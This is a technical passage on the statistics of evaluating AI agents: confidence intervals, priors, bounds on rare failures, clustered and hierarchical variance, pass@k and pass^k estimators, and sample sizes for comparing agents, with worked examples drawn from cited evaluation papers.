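A 95% confidence level means that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate p. Any particular interval either contains p or doesn't, so 95% is not the probability that it does, although many people read it that way. A Bayesian interval does allow this more natural reading, if one accepts the prior.

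The calculation is easy when the prior is a Beta distribution. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the posterior after x successes in n trials is

Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

so a and b work like successes and failures from earlier trials. Bowyer and colleagues use Beta(1, 1), which makes all success rates equally likely. After 7 successes in 10 trials the posterior is Beta(8, 4), and the 95% interval runs from 39% to 89%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies the same calculation separately to each prompt in a test, using repeated responses to that prompt.

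A prior can also include information about the agent, an option that *Don't Pass@k* (2025) mentions. Suppose the previous version of an agent succeeded in 80 of 100 trials on the same task. Adding those results to a Beta(1, 1) prior gives Beta(81, 21). If the new version then succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the interval is about 71% to 86%, compared with 39% to 89% from the ten trials alone.

But the narrower interval is reliable only if the two versions have similar success rates. If an update has broken something and the new version succeeds in only 3 of 10 trials, the same prior gives an interval of about 67% to 83%. The Wilson interval for 3 of 10 is 11% to 60%, so the two don't overlap. The old results outweigh the new ones ten to one and hide the problem that the evaluator was testing for.

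A weak prior limits this danger. The default prior in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) places about 95% of its weight on success rates between 5% and 95%, centred on 50%. According to the paper, about 10 to 20 test items are usually enough to override this prior if it is wrong. But with only five trials, even a weak prior noticeably affects the estimate.

Bowyer and colleagues' main experiment favoured Bayesian intervals. They drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. They knew this, and repeated the experiment with true rates from other distributions, including one centred on 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide with little data, but this problem shrank quickly as the data grew, and their coverage generally stayed at least as good as Wald's.

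Priors meant to contain no information can still give different estimates, especially when every trial has the same result. After 10 successes in 10 trials, the posterior mean failure rate is 8.3% with the uniform prior and 4.5% with the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses such disagreement to argue for a prior that states what the analyst believes, because "it is better to be candid than conservative."

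That advice works well for someone making their own decision, but less well for a published evaluation, because readers may not share the author's beliefs, particularly if the author also built the agent. A uniform or Jeffreys prior is a safer default there, and a result that uses an informative prior should appear next to one that doesn't. With 50 or more trials and a moderate success rate, these two priors and the Wilson formula all give nearly the same interval.

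### Failures too rare to see

For some failures, such as deleting a customer's data, even a rate of 1% may be unacceptable. If each trial fails with probability f, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 10 trials | In 100 trials | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
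| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The observed failure rate equals the true one on average whatever the sample size, but when failures are rare, most small tests will find none. With a failure rate of 1% and 10 trials, about 90% of evaluators see no failures and estimate 0%, while the other 10% see at least one and estimate 10% or more. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested the safety of language models by sending the same prompts repeatedly. The estimated failure rate was near zero after a few responses and levelled off only after a moderate number. The paper concludes that small samples systematically underestimate the risk, which isn't quite right as statistics, though the practical danger is much as the paper describes.

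The last column of the table also shows how much an evaluator can conclude from a clean record. If the failure rate were 1% or higher, 299 trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. After 299 clean trials, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. More generally, the upper limit after n clean trials is the value of f that solves

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

which gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and log(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, so the limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 10 clean trials, it gives an upper limit of 30%, when the exact value is 26%. After 100, it gives 3.0%,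 which matches the exact value to one decimal place.

The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side because the evaluator only wants to know how high the failure rate might be. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit for the failure rate after 10 trials with no failures is higher, at 31%.

Good agents will often fail a test that requires 299 trials without a failure. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. An evaluator can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but the test then needs 473 trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how to certify agents against rare harms, cites 1993 research showing that testing alone needs very many trials to demonstrate very small failure rates.

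The n in the rule of three has to count independent trials. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) checked 456 recorded trials from 114 tasks against a set of rules and found that agents never broke one particular rule. Treating all 456 trials as independent would put the upper limit on that rule's violation rate at 0.66%. But trials on the same task tend to have similar results, so the paper counts each task once, which raises the limit to 2.6%.

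A clean record is also evidence only about the failures that the grader can detect. Another rule told agents to check usage before refuelling, and no agent broke it in the 181 trials where it applied. In one of those trials, though, the agent checked usage and then refuelled contrary to its own reading. More trials would have lowered the upper limit on the violation rate without revealing that the rule missed part of the problem.

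Adding upper limits together gives a misleadingly high limit for the total. Suppose an automated process has five steps, and each has passed 300 separate tests without a failure. The rule of three gives each step's failure rate a 95% upper limit of 1%, and these limits add up to 5%. The correct 95% limit for the sum of the five rates is about 1%. If the sum were 5%, the chance that all 1,500 tests would succeed would be about e^(−300 × 0.05), or roughly one in three million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine limits.

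### Forecasting failures from near misses

A deployed model may receive billions of requests, so an evaluator can't observe every failure in advance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures from much smaller tests. Their method relies on the fact that some requests are more likely than others to produce a harmful response. They call this likelihood the request's elicitation probability. A test that sends each of 1,000 requests once may produce no harmful responses, even if some of the requests have much higher elicitation probabilities than others.

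The researchers measured the elicitation probability of each request and looked at how the highest value grows as the number of requests increases. They first converted each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reason to expect that log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, for the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. Their forecast of the highest score among n requests is the value of ψ at which the line gives S(ψ) = 1/n.

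Suppose a test of 1,000 requests finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 1 in 10^6, and the top 0.1% above 1 in 10^4. Narrowing from the top 1% to the top 0.1% reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the line in ψ is straight, each further tenfold narrowing reduces the exponent by a third of its current value.

| Number of requests | Forecast for the highest elicitation probability |
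|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

In this example, the worst of 100,000 requests would produce a harmful response about once in 60 attempts, although the worst request in the test did so only once in 10,000.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the results from larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler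 method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when a model answers every request once. This extends the earlier formula to requests with different probabilities:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one dangerous response can be high even if each request is unlikely to produce one. With 100,000 independent requests that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, it is 63%.

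These forecasts need stronger assumptions than the rule of three. The test requests must come from the same distribution as the real ones, and attackers who adapt to the model would violate that. The straight line must also continue beyond the data. The researchers checked this only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, and real deployments can be far larger. Each forecast depends on ten requests and has no confidence interval.

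OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models also don't provide log probabilities, which Jones and colleagues used in most of their experiments to compute the elicitation probability of a specific harmful sentence. Without them, the evaluator has to send each request many times and count the harmful responses. Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually with 100 responses per request. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. But 100 responses are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero, so this method works only when some of the test requests already produce harmful responses fairly often.

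The method also needs many different requests. An evaluator who repeats one fixed task has only one failure probability to measure, so there is no ranking to extend. The evaluator still needs 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1%.

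## Many tasks with a few trials each

An agent that nearly always fixes one bug may never fix the next, however many trials it gets. Most evaluations therefore use many tasks and give each one only a few trials. The average score can still be wrong because the agent was lucky or unlucky in its trials, or because the evaluator chose tasks that are easier or harder than usual. More trials of the same tasks reduce only the first error.

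### The variance of an average score

Suppose an evaluator runs K trials on each of N tasks. Task i has a true success rate p_i, and the agent succeeds in a share p̂_i of the K trials. If μ is the average success rate over all tasks of this kind, then

p̂_i − μ = (p_i − μ) + (p̂_i − p_i)

The first bracket is how much easier or harder the task is than average, and its variance is the between-task variance. The second bracket is luck in the K trials. Its variance for one task is p_i(1 − p_i)/K, and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the tasks is the within-task variance. Luck averages out to zero on easy and hard tasks alike, so the two brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Averaging over N independently chosen tasks divides the sum by N:

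variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / N

The formula is standard in survey statistics. Miller (2024) applied it to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Milletarì and Kundu derived it for agents.

The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of an agent's score on 50 tasks with a between-task variance of 0.10 and a within-task variance of 0.15. The two variances always add up to P(1 − P), where P is the average success rate, so this agent succeeds half the time.

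| Trials per task | All trials | For tasks of this kind | For these 50 tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 250 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 500 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the third column, the standard error never falls below √(0.10/50), or 4.5 points. The last column leaves out the between-task variance because it applies to claims about only these 50 tasks. Anyone repeating the study would use the same tasks, so their difficulty can't change the result from one repeat to the next.

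### Which tasks does the claim cover?

A company can use the last column if it wants an agent to produce its 50 standard monthly reports, but it needs the third column if it wants to know how well the agent writes reports in general.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that most evaluations are of the second kind. The exceptions include important open problems, where solving that particular problem is the point, and a driving test with published questions. Wang also objects that Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals are based only on the variation between repeated trials. This objection seems right, because people cite Terminal-Bench scores as evidence of how well agents handle command-line work in general. The benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks, so the omitted uncertainty from the choice of tasks could be large.

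In an intermediate case, an evaluator wants the score on a complete benchmark but has money for only some of its tasks. For a random subset of M of the N tasks, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-task variance by 1 − M/N. If the 50 tasks in the example were drawn from a benchmark of 100, this would halve the between-task variance, and the standard error with 10 trials per task would be 3.6 points.

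The third column assumes that the tasks are a random sample of their kind. Benchmark authors usually pick tasks deliberately, and the standard error doesn't include any bias this introduces. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

Lowering the temperature, where a provider still allows it, doesn't reduce the uncertainty below the 4.5-point floor. Miller gives an example of true/false questions on which a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance falls to 0, but the between-task variance rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, so a single run is as uncertain as before, and repeating it no longer helps.

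### More tasks or more trials?

When an evaluator runs K trials on each of N tasks, the within-task part of the variance depends on N and K only through the total number of trials, N × K. The between-task part shrinks as N grows. With a fixed total, new tasks are therefore better than repeated trials for a claim about tasks in general, as long as they require no extra resources.

| How to use 500 trials | Standard error |
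|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 10 trials each | 4.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 trials each | 3.6 points |
| 250 tasks, 2 trials each | 2.6 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 trial each | 2.2 points |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added questions first and then varied the wording of the prompt. Once the questions ran out, the plan of one prompt and one call per question couldn't improve further.

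One trial per task can't separate the two variances or show which tasks are unstable. Running a second trial on some tasks is enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from luck.

New tasks are often expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a benchmark of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. If a new task costs a and a trial costs b, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

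K = √((a / b) × (within-task variance / between-task variance))

Suppose a task costs $20 to write and check, and a trial costs 80 cents. With the variances above, the best K is about 6. A budget of $1,000 then pays for 40 tasks with 6 trials each, and the standard error is 5.6 points. It would be 7.2 points with 48 tasks and one trial each, and 6.3 points with 27 tasks and 20 trials each. If a task cost $3,900, the best K would be about 85, although nearly all the benefit would come from the first 20 trials.

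When no more tasks exist, the only way to reduce the error is to run more trials per task. In the example, five trials per task remove most of the avoidable error, and going from 10 to 100 reduces the error by 0.3 points.

When the set of tasks is fixed, tasks with noisier results should get more trials. A task with a success rate of 50% produces much more noise than one with 99%. The best number of trials for a task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its success rate, so the first task should get about five times as many trials as the second.

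The evaluator doesn't know p in advance, though. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a few trials on every task and use the results to distribute the rest. Every task gets at least one more trial, because the first few may all have succeeded by luck. Over 107 combinations of model and benchmark, this reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with 8 trials per task and 33.6% with 64. Running about 15% and 50% more trials, respectively, would have had the same effect. Someone who already knew every success rate could have cut the variance by about 60%. The method reduces only the error from luck in the trials, so it helps much less with claims about other tasks.

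### Clustered standard errors

The standard error of the success rate is 4.8 points for tasks in general and 1.7 points for these 50 tasks. Treating all 500 trials as independent and applying the usual formula gives √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, which is too low for tasks in general and too high for these 50.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated the mistake of treating repeated runs as independent, using 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The agent scored 48.25%, and the correct standard error for the wider population of tasks was 7.3 percentage points. Pooling all 400 results gave a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding more runs per task kept shrinking the pooled figure, although there were still only 20 tasks.

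Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Each task is a cluster, and the n results in all the clusters have an average of s̄. For result i in cluster c,

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²

The calculation adds up the deviations within each task before squaring them. Suppose the overall average is 0.5 and all ten trials of one task succeed. Each trial deviates from the average by 0.5, so the deviations add up to 5, and the square is 25. Squaring the ten deviations separately would give only 2.5. If five trials succeed and five fail, the deviations cancel out and the task adds zero to the total.

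When every task has the same number of trials, the evaluator can get almost the same answer more easily by averaging each task's trials, taking the standard deviation of these averages, and dividing it by √N. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes clustered standard errors for repeated answers to the same question.

The variances themselves are also easy to estimate:

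within-task variance = average over tasks of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) × K/(K − 1)

between-task variance = variance of the p̂_i − within-task variance / K

The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for using the observed success rate in place of the true one. The subtraction removes the variance that chance adds to the observed rates. In the AgentLens experiment, GLM-5.1 attempted 32 coding tasks five times each and passed 72.5% of its trials. The published counts give a within-task variance of 0.128. The observed success rates have a variance of 0.100, so the between-task variance is 0.100 − 0.128/5, or 0.074. The standard error of the overall success rate is 2.8 percentage points for those 32 tasks alone and 5.6 points when the rate is generalized to similar tasks. Unlimited trials on the same 32 tasks would reduce the second figure only to 4.8 points.

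Results for individual tasks also give a better estimate of how much whole runs vary. Wang simulated five runs over 100 tasks, with every result a fair coin toss. Estimating the variance from the five total scores was about 500 times less efficient than estimating it from the task results. This corresponds to a typical error in the standard deviation of about a third when using the totals, compared with less than 2% when using the task results. Readers can't make the better estimate if an evaluator publishes only the total of each run.

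### What repeated trials are worth

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The ratio ρ is also the correlation between two trials on the same task. At ρ = 0 all tasks have the same success rate, and at ρ = 1 the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task. In the 50-task example, ρ is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4.

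The effective sample size is the number of tasks, with one trial each, that would give the same standard error:

effective sample size = NK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With N = 50 tasks, K = 10 trials each and a within-task correlation of ρ = 0.4, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 109. The 500 trials estimate the success rate about as precisely as one trial on each of 109 tasks would. Adding more trials per task can't raise the effective sample size above N/ρ, which is 125 here. This reduction doesn't apply if the claim concerns only those 50 tasks.

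The intraclass correlation is often above 0.4 for recent agents. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, repeated its test to get three attempts per world. The correlation was 0.45 for its GPT agent, 0.55 for Claude, 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini. DeepSeek and Gemini failed all three attempts in most worlds.

The published figures for Claude Opus 5 on the 507 office tasks of *One Success Isn't Reliability* imply a correlation of about 0.82 between trials on the same task. Its 10,140 trials therefore had an effective sample size of roughly 610. One trial per task would have given 507, so the other 19 added about 100. Those extra trials helped measure how consistently the agent performs, but one trial on each of 100 new tasks would have improved the estimate of its average success rate on such tasks about as much.

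### Sixty-four trials per question

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the intraclass correlation alongside every agent's score. They ran up to 64 trials per question on 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants at three levels of difficulty, and 50 from FRAMES, whose questions require combining several documents. They counted a timeout as a failure. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77.

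They treat a high correlation as a sign of consistency, which can be misleading. These are their results for the 26 hardest GAIA questions, with the last two rows calculated from the published variances.

| | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Within-task variance | 0.044 | 0.094 |
| Chance that two trials agree | 91% | 81% |

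GPT-5's outcomes varied more from trial to trial here than GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues call GPT-5 much more consistent because its correlation is twice as high. GPT-4o behaved consistently, failing almost every trial, but its correlation was low because its success rate hardly differed between questions. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task likewise has a correlation of zero. Within-task variance is the better measure for a user who wants to know whether an agent will do the same thing twice.

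This also undermines their rule that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation improves too. On FRAMES, accuracy rose from 64% for GPT-4o with search to 77% for GPT-5 with search, while the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Whether that gain is real depends on the standard error of the difference. A better agent may well have a lower correlation.

Mustahsan and colleagues advise using 8 to 16 trials per question on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning, because the estimated correlation stabilizes only with that many trials. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Most of that decline seems to come from their method, which treats the variance of the observed success rates as the between-task variance without subtracting the part due to chance. With a true correlation of 0.4, this method would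 give about 0.54 with two trials, 0.44 with eight and 0.41 with 32. Subtracting the chance variance removes most of the bias even with two trials, though the estimate is still noisy when there are few questions.

So their trial counts are for estimating the correlation and aren't a minimum for estimating the success rate. For the success rate, they recommend adding questions first. In their example of 400 trials, 100 questions with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 each. The example assumes that the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, which they call typical. In their own results the ratio was at most about 3.4, but the advice holds for any ratio above zero.

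The paper also contains a formula that treats all trials as independent, which contradicts its later formula. For GPT-5 on the hardest questions, the first formula would give a 95% interval of 44% plus or minus 2.4 points. The paper instead reports an interval of 28% to 60%, which reflects the small number of questions.

### Tasks that come in groups

Tasks can be related to one another, just as trials are. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

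Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a small model's score varies when school mathematics problems repeat the same templates with different names and numbers. The standard deviation from one draw to the next was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for 100 problems from only 10 templates. The effect is smaller for SWE-bench, where tasks from the same software project have less in common. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects estimated the score only about as precisely as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

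Clustered methods work badly with few groups because they must estimate the differences between groups from so few examples. Qiu tested a bootstrap that resamples whole projects. With two projects, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. Qiu instead estimates the intraclass correlation, ρ, from other agents' published results on the same benchmark and widens the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks per project. With ten earlier submissions, this restored coverage to about 95%.

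The AgentLens tasks are also related to each other, since they are 16 scenarios in two versions each. The standard error of 5.6 points is calculated as if they were 32 independent tasks, so it is probably too low.

### Hierarchical models

Bowyer and colleagues tested Miller's clustered intervals on simulated evaluations and found that they were too narrow when there was little data. Only a Bayesian hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model.

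A hierarchical model describes each level of the data separately. In the one that Bowyer and colleagues used, the success rates of the tasks follow a Beta distribution with mean μ, and the number of successes on each task follows the coin-toss model:

p_i ~ Beta(dμ, d(1 − μ))

x_i ~ Binomial(K, p_i)

The parameter d measures how similar the tasks are. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), so a d of 1.5 gives the correlation of 0.4 in the earlier example. The evaluator puts priors on μ and d and updates both with the results from all the tasks. This gives an interval for μ that accounts for chance, differences between tasks, and uncertainty about the size of those differences.

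The model also improves the estimates for single tasks. If the evaluator knows μ and d, the estimate for a task with x successes in K trials is (dμ + x)/(d + K). Suppose μ is 50% and one task has five successes in five trials. With d = 1.5, its estimated success rate is 88%. If results on the other tasks had instead implied d = 20, meaning that success rates hardly differ between tasks, the estimate would be only 60%, because the five successes would more likely be luck.

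Milletarì and Kundu's framework has three levels: scenarios such as banking support or hotel booking, tasks within each scenario, and trials within each task. Their variance formula needs only a mean and a variance for the success rates, not the Beta distribution. They use it to calculate the uncertainty of each scenario's average, then apply it again with scenarios as the units to get the uncertainty of the overall score.

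A Qwen model attempted about 100 tasks in each of five business scenarios. Before further training, its success rates were 53%, 48%, 46%, 64% and 48%, each with a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The average is 52%, with a standard error of 1.5 points if it describes only those five areas of business. The standard error rises to 3.3 points if the average is meant to describe business work in general, because the differences between areas then add uncertainty. The 3.3-point figure is rough, since a standard deviation estimated from five values is typically off by about a third.

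### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Both can show differences that the average success rate hides. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the Qwen model with a version trained further on such tasks, the average success rate had clearly risen, but pass@5 had not. The training had mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

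If a task has c successes in n trials, the unbiased estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. The second formula is the share of those choices that contain only successes. The evaluator calculates the value for each task first and then averages over the tasks.

Both formulas require at least k trials per task because they count the ways to choose k trials from those run. With fewer than k trials, no other unbiased estimator exists either, because the expected value of any estimate from n trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and p^k has degree k.

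Some evaluators use (c/n)^k instead, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. This can be computed from any number of trials, but it is too high on average because lucky results raise the kth power more than unlucky ones lower it. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its true pass^8 is 16.8%, but (c/n)^8 averages 28.7% with 10 trials.

The unbiased estimator can be far off when a task has only a few trials. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials, for which the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%. The paper interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, but if the agent's success rate really is 80%, the chance is 16.8%. With 10 trials, the formula can only give 0% (for fewer than 8 successes), 2.2% (for 8), 20% (for 9) or 100% (for 10).

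| Successes in 10 trials | Probability | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

The estimates average 16.8%, as they should, but their standard deviation is 30 points, while the observed success rate in the same trials has a standard error of 13 points.

For a dependable agent, estimating pass^k always takes more trials than estimating the average success rate, p, to the same precision. A small error in p causes an error about kp^(k−1) times as large in p^k. For p = 0.9 and k = 8, that factor is 3.8, so matching the precision takes about 3.8², or nearly 15, times as many trials. The next table gives the exact standard errors for one task with a success rate of 90%, where the true pass^8 is 43%.

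| Trials | Standard error of the success rate | Standard error of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.6 points | 49.5 points |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 27.6 points |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 16.7 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 11.6 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 5.1 points |

Averaging over a fixed set of 50 such tasks divides the figures in both columns by about seven. Eight trials per task would then give the success rate to within 1.5 points and pass^8 to within 7 points. The gap between these margins is smaller when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on each of most tasks.

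Using as few trials as the formula allows makes each task count as either 0 or 1, which is especially risky with a small benchmark. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on 119 positions from Chinese chess, with three trials each. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of its trials and had a pass^3 of 5.9%, or about seven positions. In random subsets of ten positions, its pass^3 was zero about half the time.

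## Comparing two agents and deciding when to stop

Suppose one agent succeeds in 30 of 50 trials and another in 35. Their observed success rates are 10 percentage points apart, but two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Both rates have sampling error, so comparing two agents takes more trials than measuring one. An evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops once they look convincing will also find differences that don't exist.

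### Significance and power

A significance test starts from the assumption that the two agents are equally good. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, called the significance level, the evaluator concludes that the agents differ. At the usual level of 5%, an evaluator comparing equally good agents will wrongly conclude that they differ 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when one exists, and evaluators often aim for 80%.

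Together, the significance level and the power determine the number of trials. Let the true success rates be p₁ and p₂, with a difference of δ and an average of p̄, and let each agent have n trials. If the agents were equally good, the standard error of the difference would be √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n), and a significant result has to exceed 1.96 times that. In fact the observed difference varies around δ, with a standard error of √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). It passes the threshold 80% of the time if δ lies 0.84 of these standard errors above it. Solving for n gives

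n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / δ²

At a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires (1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671)² / 0.1², or about 356 trials per agent. Distinguishing 50% from 80% requires about 39 per agent.

| True success rates | Trials per agent |
|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
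| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |

With 50 trials per agent, the test would detect a true difference between 60% and 70% only about 18% of the time. The observed difference would have to be about 19 points, nearly twice the true one, to count as significant, so a small study that finds a difference will usually overestimate it.

The formula applies to repeated trials on one task. It also applies to one trial on each of n tasks if each agent gets its own random set of tasks.

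### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Two agents' success rates can differ significantly at the 5% level even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so readers who only check for overlap, as many do, can miss a difference. Suppose one agent succeeds in 120 of 200 trials and the other in 140 of 200. Their Wilson intervals overlap, at 53% to 67% and 63% to 76%, but the p-value for the difference is about 0.04.

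The two agents' 95% confidence intervals separate only when the difference between their success rates exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), as Miller explains. If both standard errors are 3 points, separate intervals require a difference of 11.8 points, while a test of the difference requires only 8.3. In the earlier case of 60% against 70% with 356 trials each, requiring separate intervals would reduce the power from 80% to about 52%.

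If two agents' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, that is good evidence that their success rates differ. Checking whether one agent's score lies outside the other's interval is much less reliable, because it ignores the error in the first agent's score. For two equally good agents with equal standard errors, this check wrongly indicates a difference 17% of the time.

### Pairing by task

If both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their results task by task. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. With K trials per agent on each of N tasks, the variance of the average difference is

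(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / N

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the agents' within-task variances. The remaining term, ω², is the variance of the difference between their true success rates from task to task:

ω² = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B)

The more the two agents' hard tasks overlap, the larger the covariance and the smaller ω². The agent in the earlier 50-task example had a between-task variance of 0.10 and a within-task variance of 0.15. If two such agents have success rates with a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, ω² is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.16, or 0.04. The table gives the standard error of the difference in percentage points.

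| Trials per task | Different tasks for each agent | Same tasks, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

Pairing can't remove the within-task variance, because the two agents' token draws are independent. Even if both agents had identical success rates on every task, one trial per task would leave a standard error of √(0.30/50), or 7.7 percentage points, in the difference between their measured rates.

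Wang measured how much this matters using published results for many pairs of models. After pairing, luck usually contributed more to the error than differences between tasks did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. Either pairing the results or averaging repeated answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

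Averaging may help less with newer agents such as Claude Opus 5, which nearly always repeat their outcome on a task.

Wang's rule of thumb for one trial per task is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. On 500 tasks with scores near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a lead becomes significant at about 4.4 points.

Replacing δ with the smallest difference worth detecting gives Miller's formula for the number of tasks:

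N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Miller's example contains an error. It assumes that two models' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and that there is no within-task variance. Under these assumptions, pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, not to 1/9 as Miller says. Detecting a 3-point difference therefore takes about 730 questions, not 969.

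### McNemar's test

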